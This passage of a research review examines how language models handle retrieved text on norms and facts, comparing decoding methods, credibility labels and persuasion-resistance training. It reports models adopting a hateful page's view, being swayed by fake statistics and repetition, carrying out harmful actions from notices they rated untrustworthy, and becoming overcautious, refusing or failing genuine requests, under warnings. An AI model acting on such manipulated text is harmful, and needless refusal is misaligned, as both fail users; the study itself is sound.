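Later results are less consistent. Bi and colleagues found that the opinion prompt, which presents the passage as a statement by someone named Bob, raised Qwen2-7B's rate of following the passage from 24.0% to 58.0% when combined with an instruction, but lowered Llama 3's from 35.8% to 32.7%. In Fu's experiments on ECARE_KRE, the opinion prompt did slightly worse than labelling the passage "Context" and the question "Question".

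For a factual question, the opinion prompt is a trick, because the user wants to know who runs Twitter and Bob doesn't exist. But the column really is one person's opinion, so the prompt replaces a contested question with a factual one about the writer. "Is it wrong to post the pictures, in the columnist's opinion?" has a correct answer, which a researcher can check by reading the column. The model can answer yes without endorsing the columnist's norm, and it can describe the hateful page accurately without agreeing with it.

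Reporting the columnist's view stays separate from endorsing it only while the answer is attributed to the columnist. If a program asks for the columnist's opinion and then shows the user only "Yes, it is wrong", the answer reads as a verdict. Even an accurate account of one columnist's view also won't settle what the parent with the pictures should do.

The same change could improve the training data. A developer could reverse a norm in a passage and reward the model for giving the reversed answer only when the question asks what the passage claims. This would train the model to report the passage accurately without training it to agree.

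### Matching stories to rules

Han and colleagues offer the best evidence for following supplied text on questions of value. In their tests of normative RAG, a model judges stories using retrieved rules of thumb. An action such as refusing a request can be acceptable in one situation and rude in another, so a rule has to fit the situation as well as the action.

Finding the right rule is hard because a story and a rule may share almost no words. A user might describe months of a friend's slights and ask whether it was wrong to stop calling. The relevant rule might say that you should distance yourself from people who consistently treat you with disrespect. Han and colleagues' method, IREA, has a language model rewrite both texts as a *situation* (the setting in which somebody acts) and a *behaviour* (the action to judge). In this example, the situation is a friend's repeated disrespect and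 the behaviour is avoiding the friend. The system then retrieves the rules whose rewritten versions best match the rewritten story.

They tested this on two datasets. Scruples contains personal anecdotes, which a model must judge right or wrong. NormAd contains short stories set in named countries, and the model must say whether a character's action is acceptable there. With one common search model, rewriting raised the share of cases in which the matching rule appeared in the top ten results from 49.1% to 65.5% on Scruples and from 71.0% to 91.1% on NormAd.

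The model's verdicts improved as well:

| Model and dataset | No rule | Top retrieved rule | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Scruples | 57.8% | 67.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NormAd | 78.8% | 92.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Scruples | 70.7% | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, NormAd | 80.1% | 95.3% | 97.9% |

These are large gains for a method that leaves the judging model unchanged. On NormAd, a single retrieved rule works nearly as well as the matching one. The search ranked the matching rule first for only 30% of stories, so a closely related rule must often have been enough.

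### Where the rules came from

The experiments assume that the rules are right. The prompt for Scruples describes them as "rules of thumb that describe right and wrong actions". *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) goes further, with a NormAd prompt that tells the model the supplied rule "is always accurate". A model that follows such a rule is following instructions, which is much easier than deciding whether a web page is credible.

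The verdicts in *Scruples* (2020) are also a less reliable standard than the word "accuracy" suggests. They come from members of an online community, with a median of eight judgments per anecdote, so they report that community's norms. A model that misjudges those norms may still be right about the ethics.

Scruples has no rules, so Han and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one for each story. They cite a procedure from *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), in which a model is given a question and its answer and writes the rule behind them. If Han and colleagues followed this exactly, Claude's prompt included the community's verdict, and the rule could reveal that verdict to the model being tested. They print their other prompts but not this one, so it is unclear whether the verdict was included. The rules can't have revealed every verdict, since Qwen still misjudged a fifth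 of the stories when given the matching rule. But if the prompt left out the verdicts, the rules contain Claude's own moral judgments, and part of the gain comes from giving a weaker model a stronger model's opinions.

Some rules are nearly verdicts on the stories they are matched with. In one story, somebody rubs snow in the narrator's face and the narrator punches him three times in the head. The matching rule is not to respond to playful or minor provocations with violence, "even if you have warned someone beforehand". A real collection would rarely contain a rule that fits the user's case so closely.

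Han and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 2,000 rules from a separate dataset. With the top rule, Qwen's accuracy on Scruples rose from 57.8% to 62.9%, about half the earlier gain. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 70.7% to 66.4%, so a single imperfect rule can evidently make a more capable model less accurate. It took ten rules to raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 72.0%, slightly above its starting point.

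The NormAd results have a different weakness. *NormAd* (2024) reports that the reviewers who checked the dataset had to say whether each answer was correct "given the Selected Rule and the Story". The answer key therefore follows from the rule, and a score of 95% shows that the model can apply a rule to a story. Han and colleagues also dropped the stories labelled neutral, because a model could get them right only if it received irrelevant rules. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of these labels, also links neutrality to irrelevance in its title. Dropping these stories is reasonable for a study of search quality, but they would have tested whether a model can set aside a rule that doesn't apply.

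Han and colleagues never supplied deliberately wrong or reversed rules. They varied the quality of the rules by having models of different sizes write them, but measured only the effect on search. One of their failure cases suggests what can happen when a retrieved rule fits the situation badly. The narrator secretly reads a partner's messages while she is in the shower. The system retrieves a rule about leaving people who repeatedly violate your privacy, and the model wrongly judges that the narrator acted rightly. *The Culture Within* (2026) finds that models often adopt norms in the prompt that contradict the real ones.

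So the results support the claim that even a small model can use a rule well when the rule is correct and applies to the case. This is useful for an organisation that maintains its own code of conduct, or for a well-checked collection of local customs. When a question is contested, however, the people who write the rules decide the answer in advance.

### Warning the model that a norm may be wrong

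Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *NORMCRAFT*. In their system, one model generates up to three norms that might apply to the user's question, and a second model, the responder, answers with those norms in its prompt. If a user asks for advice about sunscreen, for instance, the norms may lead the responder to mention local expectations about clothing. The prompt includes a warning that the supplied knowledge "may be incomplete or wrong" and an instruction to use it only when relevant.

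Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 1,290 examples from 124 countries and regions. Many of the norms appear in three scenes: one where nobody has acted yet, one where somebody follows the norm, and one where somebody breaks it. The generator has to output the same norm for all three, so it can't infer the norm just from what people do in the scene.

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark of cultural norms. The share of answers that mentioned the reference norm at least once rose from 52.4% without supplied norms to 76.8% with them. The average share of an answer's claims about norms that matched the reference rose from 31.7% to 53.2%. Fine-tuning the responder on the same scenes raised these figures only to 58.8% and 39.1%. This supports Han and colleagues' view that norms are easier to supply than to store in a model, although NORMCRAFT also used a second,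 larger model. The same generator without fine-tuning reached 72.7% on the first measure, so most of that gain came from adding a generator rather than from fine-tuning it.

Retrieval did much worse. When Zhang and colleagues searched the generator's training norms and gave the responder the three best matches, the share of answers that mentioned the reference norm fell to between 49% and 51%, slightly below the result with no norms. Their collection was small and not designed to cover the test questions, whereas Han and colleagues' main tests had a matching rule for every story. Much of the benefit of normative RAG may depend on having a matching rule to retrieve.

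The experiments do not show whether the warning helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the system without it or deliberately insert false norms. They acknowledge that an incorrect or overly broad norm can influence the answer, and that the system has no calibrated measure of confidence and no explicit way to resolve conflicts between norms. No one checked the norms earlier in the process either. The prompt that produced the training scenes instructed the model to take the source norms as fixed and not to "re-extract, classify or fact-check them".

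That leaves any checking to the responder, which can check only against its trained-in defaults. The system supplies norms because those defaults are incomplete. A responder that has little information about a country's customs is most likely to need the supplied norm and least able to detect when it is false.

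## The view that the model should weigh the text against its own confidence

A model that can check a text only against its trained-in defaults will still sometimes be right to keep them. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model correctly answered that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979, but changed its answer to 1978 after reading a passage that mentioned "a major announcement in 1978". The passage wasn't false, but it didn't answer the question. Tao and Agrawal found that three open models and two of OpenAI's, including GPT-5.2, lost correct answers in this way.

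On the second view, the model's reliance on the text should therefore vary by question. The model should keep its answer if it is confident and the text adds little, and follow the text if it is unsure or the text is decisive. This sounds right for value-laden claims too. A model should not drop a firm norm because one web page contradicts it, but it should accept a good survey about a custom it has little knowledge of. The methods estimate the model's knowledge in different ways, but nearly all use its own probabilities.

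### Matching the push to the disagreement

CAD amplifies the text's influence by a power *a* that the developer fixes in advance. *ADACAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates *a* for every token, from how much the text changed the model's prediction. It takes a large change as a sign of conflict and pushes strongly towards the text, but pushes only weakly when a small change suggests agreement.

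Their measure of change is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The program averages the probabilities from the pass with the text and the pass without it, then measures how far each set lies from the average. An equivalent formula uses entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

a = H(average) − ½ × [H(with text) + H(without text)]

Wang and colleagues measure entropy in bits, so the divergence ranges from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 1, when they have no token in common.

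They tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on NQ-SWAP, where every passage contains a substituted answer, and on a companion set whose passages they had edited to agree with the model's own answers. CAD scored 79.6% on the first and 64.0% on the second, while ordinary decoding scored 51.6% and 88.2%. AdaCAD scored between them on both, at 62.8% and 86.4%, and had the best average of the three. The highest *a* within an answer averaged 0.45 on the conflicting passages and 0.28 on the others, so the measure responds to conflict but doesn't fall to zero without it. AdaCAD's gains were smaller on instruction-tuned models. On average, it scored one point higher than ordinary decoding with the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and one point lower with the tuned Mistral-7B.

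### AdaCAD on an essay and a hateful page

In the earlier example, a father's essay raised the probability that reading a teenager's messages is "acceptable" from 0.30 to 0.60. AdaCAD computes *a* as the entropy at the average probability, 0.45, minus the mean of the entropies at 0.60 and 0.30, which gives *a* = 0.993 − ½ × (0.971 + 0.881) = 0.067. The essay had multiplied the odds by 3.5, to 1.5, so AdaCAD's odds are 1.5 × 3.5^0.067 = 1.63, a probability of 0.62. CAD with *a* = 1 gave 0.84. On a contested question, AdaCAD adds little to the effect the essay already had.

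Now suppose a skilfully written hateful page argues that the children of a certain ethnic group deserve less privacy, and raises the probability of "yes" from 0.02 to 0.50. The average of the two probabilities is 0.26, and *a* = 0.827 − ½ × (1 + 0.141) = 0.256. The page multiplied the odds of "yes" by 49, which made them even. AdaCAD raises them further, to 1 × 49^0.256 = 2.7, so the probability that the model agrees with the page rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

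This happens because the default was so firm. If the default had been 0.30 and the page had again left the model at 0.50, *a* would have been only 0.03 and the result 0.51. Once a text has brought the model to an even split, AdaCAD pushes it harder towards the text the more certain it had been of the opposite. This is reasonable for facts if the text is reliable, because such a large shift probably reflects good evidence that something changed. When the default is a firm norm, however, the shift may only show that a bigoted text was persuasive.

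AdaCAD is much safer than CAD when the text changes the model's probabilities only slightly. When the hateful page raised "yes" from 0.001 to 0.02, CAD took it to 0.29, while AdaCAD would leave it at 0.02. This protection is weaker for long answers. The divergence tends to be low in their first few words, so Wang and colleagues never let *a* fall below 0.3 on such tasks. With that floor, the hateful page's 0.02 becomes 0.05, and the father's essay ends at 0.69 instead of 0.62.

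### Adding a measure of confidence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't show whether a text made the model more or less certain. *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) adds two signals that distinguish these cases. The entropy gap is the model's uncertainty without the text minus its uncertainty with it, so a large positive gap means the text made the model much more certain. Peakedness is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens when the text is in the prompt. *CoCoA* also replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the related Rényi divergence, set to give more weight to improbable tokens.

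On the two test sets described above, CoCoA's reported scores were 80.8% where the passages conflict, matching CAD, and 86.6% where they agree, matching AdaCAD. Across six question-answering datasets, it beat AdaCAD by an average of 9.2 points with the same Llama model.

It is doubtful, however, that the confidence signals produced these gains. The published formula blends the predictions made with and without the text, and at its highest setting it is ordinary decoding with the text. Blending in memory should not make a model follow altered passages more often than ordinary decoding does, yet CoCoA scored 88.3% on the full NQ-SWAP set, against 55.7% for ordinary decoding. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public code and found that it differs from the published formula. By default, the code fixes the blend at one half and adds a CAD-style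 term, which makes it equivalent to CAD with *a* = 0.5. If that code produced the published scores, the confidence signals did not contribute to them.

Other groups have also had mixed results with CoCoA. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, CoCoA lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on one set of questions from 29.0% to 6.8%. Tao and Agrawal traced some of the variation to a default setting that stops the model from ending its answer early. Turning that setting off raised one model's score from 22.2% to 63.2%.

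To detect conflict, *FIDES* (2026) also measures how much the text changes the model's internal activations and whether its intermediate predictions stay stable. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether a conflict exists and uses ordinary decoding if it predicts none.

### Letting the model keep its answer

AdaCAD never moves a prediction back towards the model's memory. Even when its adjustment is weakest, the text keeps its ordinary influence, which was enough to produce the wrong date for China. Two methods from 2026 can favour the model's memory over the text.

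Tao and Agrawal's No-Worse CAD makes up to two checks at each token:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the model's top choice without the text leads the runner-up by at least 0.3, the program discards the text's influence and uses the prediction from memory.
2. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the text, as long as the top choice there leads by at least 0.05. If neither condition holds, it falls back on a contrastive method such as CoCoA.

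One test used passages containing a plausible but wrong detail, such as a nearby year. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.4% of the questions correctly with no passage, 36.2% with the misleading passage, and 11.4% with the misleading passage under CAD. No-Worse CAD raised accuracy to 66.0%. It used the contrastive fallback for 1% to 2% of tokens, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing between the text and the model's memory rather than mixing them.

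In a version with only the first check, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 helped the model keep 94.4% of its correct answers when passages were misleading, up from 87.6%. But helpful passages then corrected 45.5% of its wrong answers, down from 83.3%.

Jiang and colleagues' method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), compares confidence directly. It is their example of a broader "conflict-aware" approach, which does not assume that the text is more reliable than memory. They write the whole family of contrastive methods as one formula:

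p ∝ p(without text)^(1−τ) × p(with text)^τ

The model answers from memory when τ is 0 and decodes ordinarily when τ is 1, while CAD with *a* = 1 corresponds to τ = 2. Suppose memory favours the right answer and the text favours a wrong one. As τ rises, the odds of the right answer fall steadily, dropping below 1 somewhere between τ = 0 and τ = 1. Any setting above 1 makes the error worse. When the text is right and memory is wrong, the odds of the right answer instead rise above 1 within that same range, so no fixed τ suits both situations.

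Their rule therefore picks a direction for each token by comparing the model's highest token probability with and without the text. If it is higher with the text, τ is 1 plus the divergence, as in AdaCAD. Otherwise, τ is 1 minus the divergence, which pulls the prediction back towards memory.

To test this, they asked each model three versions of every question with no text and kept the facts that it got right all three times or wrong all three times. They then supplied passages with right or wrong answers. When memory was right and the passage wrong, ordinary decoding gave the right answer in 1% to 5% of cases across four models, and CAD in fewer than 1%. ARR raised this to between 16% and 33%, a big improvement, but the models still failed at least two thirds of the time. When memory was wrong and the passage right, ARR did little harm. The share of correct answers fell by two to four percentage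 points on three of the models and rose by 15 on the fourth.

### Three texts compared

A third invented case applies these gates to a reported norm. By default, a model gives a probability of 0.05 to the claim that most people expect you to ask before posting a photograph of their child. A sound, recent survey raises this to 0.60. The table gives the final probability of the answer that each text supports, assuming one-word answers.

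| | Father's essay | Hateful page | Sound survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With the text, ordinary decoding | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| CAD (*a* = 1) | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AdaCAD | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ARR | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| No-Worse CAD | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

ARR handles the hateful page much better than AdaCAD. The model was 98% sure before reading the page and evenly split afterwards, so ARR favors the model's memory over the page. But it also favors memory over the survey, and a program that prints the most probable answer would output that people don't expect to be asked. No-Worse CAD keeps the default in every column. Its first check is meant to detect uninformative text, but the divergence is only 0.28 even for a survey that reverses the model's preferred answer.

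So the model should accept the survey and resist the page, but these methods either accept both or resist both. Adjusting the thresholds won't solve this, because the survey and the page shift the model's probabilities in almost the same way, from a confident default to something near an even split. The survey is evidence about what people expect, while the page attacks a norm that the model ought to keep, and the probabilities don't capture this difference.

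### Training a model to resist and to accept

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model this difference. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) was an early attempt, using trivia questions and another model's arguments in place of retrieved text.

Two models debated each question, generating several alternative replies at every turn, so each debate branched like a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. A reply such as "I disagree", which contains no answer, could therefore score well if it led the debate to the right one. Preference training then used pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies, some of which rewarded keeping a correct answer and others giving up a wrong one.

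The table shows how the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did on a test with equal numbers of both situations.

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only on resistance destroyed the large model's ability to accept good corrections. It improved resistance in two smaller models but not in the large one, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Training only on acceptance had the reverse effect on the large model and little effect on the smaller ones. Balanced training had the best overall score on all three models. It also stopped the large model from giving in when a user simply asked whether it was sure. Before training, that question had cut the model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%.

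Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then found that they could predict whether a balanced model would switch answers 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This policy works well on trivia, where more plausible answers tend to be correct. On the father's essay, the model would keep whatever view its earlier training had made more probable.

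The scoring is also hard to transfer to contested questions, because each point in the tree depends on a list of correct answers and no such list exists for them. A developer could write one, but it would then be training its own opinions into the model and labeling disagreement with them "negative persuasion".

### Learning when a rule applies

*When Context Misleads* (September 2026) addresses the slightly different question of whether a rule in the prompt has "jurisdiction" over the user's question. Its benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, contains 3,500 pseudoscientific items. In one, a user presents a home-made law of mechanics in which force equals mass times *final* velocity divided by time, and works through three examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The home-made law gives 24 newtons,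 while real physics, which uses the change in velocity, gives 8.

The main score is the share of answers that match the real rule, among those that match either the real rule or the false one. Larger models did not score higher. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 and 14 billion parameters), accuracy on ordinary tests of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the score for resisting false rules fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Models that are better at extracting a rule from the prompt evidently aren't better at noticing that the rule doesn't apply. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 55.1%.

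The proposed remedy is to train on matched pairs of prompts that share a question and a correct answer. In one prompt, the worked examples follow a rule that applies, and in the other they follow a private or hypothetical rule that doesn't. The training rewards only the final answer, so the model has to work out from the wording whether the rule applies. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, this raised resistance from 24.1% to 36.9% and ordinary learning from examples from 72.3% to 78.4%. An older method that trains the model only to follow the examples cut resistance to 8.3%. Resistance did not improve in the smallest model trained, which has 4 billion parameters.

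The model might have merely learned to distrust words like "private". To check this, the researchers wrote prompts in which the rule did apply, calling it private in one version and official in the other. The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to both versions 96.8% of the time.

All of these tests concern facts, but the idea of jurisdiction may suit norms better than it suits physics, because customs apply in some places and not in others. A developer could pair a club's rule against phones with one question about behaviour in that club and another about behaviour in a nearby restaurant. Both questions have checkable answers. This would teach a model the useful skill of limiting a reported norm to the group that holds it, but it would not help the model decide whether the club's rule is a good one.

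### What confidence in a norm measures

For factual questions, a researcher can check whether answers a model gives with about 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. If the model is overconfident, the developer can correct for it.

Even for facts, confidence partly reflects repetition. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that when a text contradicted a model's own answer, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the fact's popularity cut the odds of following the text by 31% to 40%. This is often sensible for facts, because a model is less likely to be wrong about something that thousands of web pages repeat. For norms, repetition shows only that many people wrote the same thing. A model trained entirely on books from 1800 would probably be very confident that women should not vote, and ARR would help it keep that view when given a good argument against it.

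Later value training adds a second source of confidence that is no easier to interpret. Preference training has no built-in stopping point, so a default confidence of 0.98 instead of 0.90 may reflect longer training rather than a stronger case.

Low confidence can also have more than one cause. When a model gives two dates for a battle similar probabilities, it probably hasn't learned the date, and relying on a history book is sensible. When it gives "acceptable" and "unacceptable" similar probabilities, that may be because its training data contained plenty of good arguments on both sides. In that case, the father's essay is one more argument in a debate the model already represents well. A method that treats an even split as ignorance will base the answer on whichever essay the search engine returned.

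Defenders of weighing have a good reply for reported norms, because these can be checked. A researcher can ask a model what people in forty countries think about divorce and compare its confidence with survey results to find out where it is reliable. Daryani and colleagues have done part of this work by showing that models' estimates of national values lag several years behind the surveys. A developer who knew the size of the lag could lower the weight of the default on fast-moving topics. That would fix the survey column in the table, but the system would have to recognise that the question is about what people think, and none of these decoders attempts this.

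A weaker reply for firm norms is that the developer made those defaults confident on purpose, so a rule that favors confident defaults does what the developer wants. This is a good reason to prefer ARR to AdaCAD when hateful pages are a risk, but the same rule also protects every outdated custom the model is sure about. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate scores the text's credibility with a single number and ignores how reliable its source is. The gate therefore treats a national statistics office and an anonymous hate site the same way if they move the model's probabilities by the same amount.

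## The view that the model should weigh the text by its source

People routinely consider who is making a claim, which those decoders ignore. Most people would more readily believe that Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services if they read it in an Amazon announcement than in a stranger's post with the same wording. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that this is sound when the listener can't check a claim directly. For instance, a conservative policy institute's argument for a carbon tax is different evidence from the same argument made by an environmental group, because making it may harm the institute.

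On this version of the weighing view, the developer should give the model each document's author, date, and source type, and prompt or train it to use that information.

### Adding the source to the prompt

In source-aware prompting, the software puts a short header above each retrieved passage and adds instructions for using it. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an example with two conflicting documents about calibrating sensors. One is from an engineering wiki, with a header giving the author, version, date and a confidence score of 0.90, and the other is a chat message from an intern, with a score of 0.267. The instructions are to prefer the higher-confidence source when documents conflict, and always to cite the source, version and date.

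The author and date are facts the model can weigh for itself, whereas the confidence score is a judgment the system has already made from the source's authority, the document's age and users' feedback.

Credibility-aware training teaches a model to use such judgments. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that even ChatGPT was not very sensitive to credibility labels in its prompt. They therefore built about 15,000 training examples in which each passage was labelled high, medium or low credibility, based on how well it matched the question. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned smaller models to write similar explanations.

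In their tests, the label could also reflect a document's age, T, and the reliability of its source, S. With relevance R and reliability S numbered from 1 (low) to 3 (high), the rule is:

credibility = min( max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Suppose the threshold is two months, and a reliable newspaper published a highly relevant article five months ago. The article loses two levels for its age and gets a 1, the lowest rating. An article from an unreliable source also gets a 1, however recent and relevant it is.

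On a news quiz that mixed real articles with fabricated ones, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 20.4% without labels and 31.5% with them, while a Mistral model with the new training scored 61.3%. The labels were unusually accurate because Pan and colleagues had generated the fake articles and knew which to mark as unreliable. The penalty for age also suits news better than ethics, since an argument doesn't become wrong by getting old. On a question about free speech, it would count against John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

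In practice, source-trust labels can be wrong, and an attacker might change them. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose that the evidence alone should determine a fact-checking model's verdict, and that the labels should affect only its confidence and whether it asks to search further. To test this, they swapped the high and low labels without changing the texts or source names. In their main test, the swap changed 7.6% to 20.3% of confident verdicts, depending on the model. In one case, raising the label on a Facebook post made a model switch from supporting a claim about a funeral to refuting it, with 95% confidence both times.

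They then trained models to give the same correct verdict on both versions of each claim. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the rate of changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings. It had no detectable effect on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Judging a text without regard to its source works better for an essay than for a survey. A reader can follow an essay's reasoning whoever wrote it, but can't tell from a survey report whether anybody asked the questions, so the verdict on a survey has to take its source into account.

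### Which sources models prefer

Models prefer some sources to others even without labels. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation, such as someone's nationality. Both versions were equally plausible, and the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. They measured how much attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer.

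All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government came first in the overall ranking. Favouring institutions seems a sensible default for a date of birth, but Schuster and colleagues warn that marginalised people can sometimes be more credible. If a ministry and the members of a minority disagree about what that minority finds acceptable, the members may well be the better source.

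Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When the prompt contained the same social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model favoured the repeated table, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Naming two different users above a single table shifted the models by only about 6 points. Repeating the text therefore had more effect than attributing it to a second user. This is a problem for web searches about customs, which may return many copies of one press release.

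An instruction to assess credibility and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the repetition effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with and without a repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this fine-tuning cut the effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences.

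### Looking like a good source

A page on the open web can imitate a good source. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests how often AI research systems adopt false conclusions from misleading documents. The rate was 61.0% for high-authority sources and 46.2% for low-authority ones. Format mattered more, with a rate of 61.0% for documents that looked like academic papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts.

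Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, examined how such presentation competes with agreement among other sources. They gave six models simulated workplace conversations in which four sources estimated a quantity, and varied how one analyst supported a figure. Their source preference index measures the analyst's influence:

index = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's figure − others' average)

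An index of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the others' figure, and 1 means that it matched the analyst's. In one trial, the others put a company's customer retention at about 82%. The analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That precision is impossible for the study described, which covered 2,400 customers and should have given an interval about four points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated 52% to 55%. At 55%, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82.

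A plausible description of the analyst's method moved models most of the way from the consensus towards the analyst's figure. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible ones had about 74% of that extra effect. The models could recognise the problem, since all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone.

Presentation mattered most when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, and had almost no effect when most sources agreed with the analyst. The index is less sensitive in the second case, because the others' average is closer to the analyst's figure, but measurements inside one of the models showed the same pattern. If this carries over to norms, a hateful page written like a research report could outweigh several ordinary pages that contradict it.

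Telling the models to evaluate sources critically made no meaningful difference. A checklist of the exact statistical flaws had more effect, but Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced blanket scepticism. That description fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose index for valid statistics fell from 0.72 to 0.42. It fits GPT-5.4 less well, because its index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. However, a developer could write such a checklist only if they already knew the flaws.

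### Recognising a reliable source without relying on it

Even an accurate record of a source's reliability may not affect a model's answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 scenarios with conflicting reports. In one test, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed. They also asked the models separately which source had the better record.

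| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The benchmark does not treat either choice as correct. But if the records were a reliable guide and only two answers were possible, the source with the better record would be right seven times in eight, so GPT-6 Sol's policy looks best. GPT-5.4's answers depended little on the records but strongly on whether the reports came from independent evidence, which would help when a search returns many copies of one story.

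Zhang, Jiang and Lu tried prompting on three models, and it helped two of them. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of the exchange from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 for Qwen3.6-27B. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to about 65 points for both. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point throughout.

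A rule for weighting text by its source needs to be chosen carefully, because recency is easy to mistake for reliability. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a source-aware prompt that gave more weight to recent evidence. The prompt reduced unsafe recommendations by only 5% in a 32-billion-parameter model, which deferred to recently retrieved documents even when they were misleading. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's automated scoring agreed poorly with human judges.

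In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on notices they rate as not credible. Five models rated the credibility of false notices about payments, passwords and schedules on a seven-point scale. A user then asked them to act on each notice with simulated tools. When a model had rated a notice 3 or lower, it still carried out the harmful action in 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of cases.

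The models did this partly because they were obeying the user. When users only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the overall rate for distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. Rating the notice also helped somewhat, since harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points when the models skipped this step. A warning about misinformation helped four of the five models but could make them too cautious. It cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

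Fine-tuning on false and genuine notices was more selective, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful actions on real attacks fell from 77.5% to 27.3%, while correct actions on genuine requests stayed near 97%. Without the rating step, harmful actions fell only from 92.2% to 70.9%, and the results varied between training runs.

These actions were based on factual notices, not moral judgments. Still, a developer shouldn't assume a model that rates a hateful page untrustworthy will also disregard it, so the developer has to check the model's answer as well as its rating.

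### What a source can be an authority on

The case for using sources is strong for reported norms. A survey institute can find out what people accept, and other researchers can check its work by repeating the survey. A model can weigh the result better if it has the institute's name and the survey's date, sample and questions.

A statute has a different kind of authority. If it requires a parent's permission before anyone posts a child's photograph, the statute itself makes that the law. It is weaker evidence of what people accept, since a law can be unpopular or widely ignored. A source's authority therefore depends on the question, and a single credibility score can't represent a document that is decisive on the law but much less informative about public opinion.

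Models change their assessments of contested claims according to the source, even though a survey or statute does not settle what people ought to do. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with statements on social and political topics. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle.

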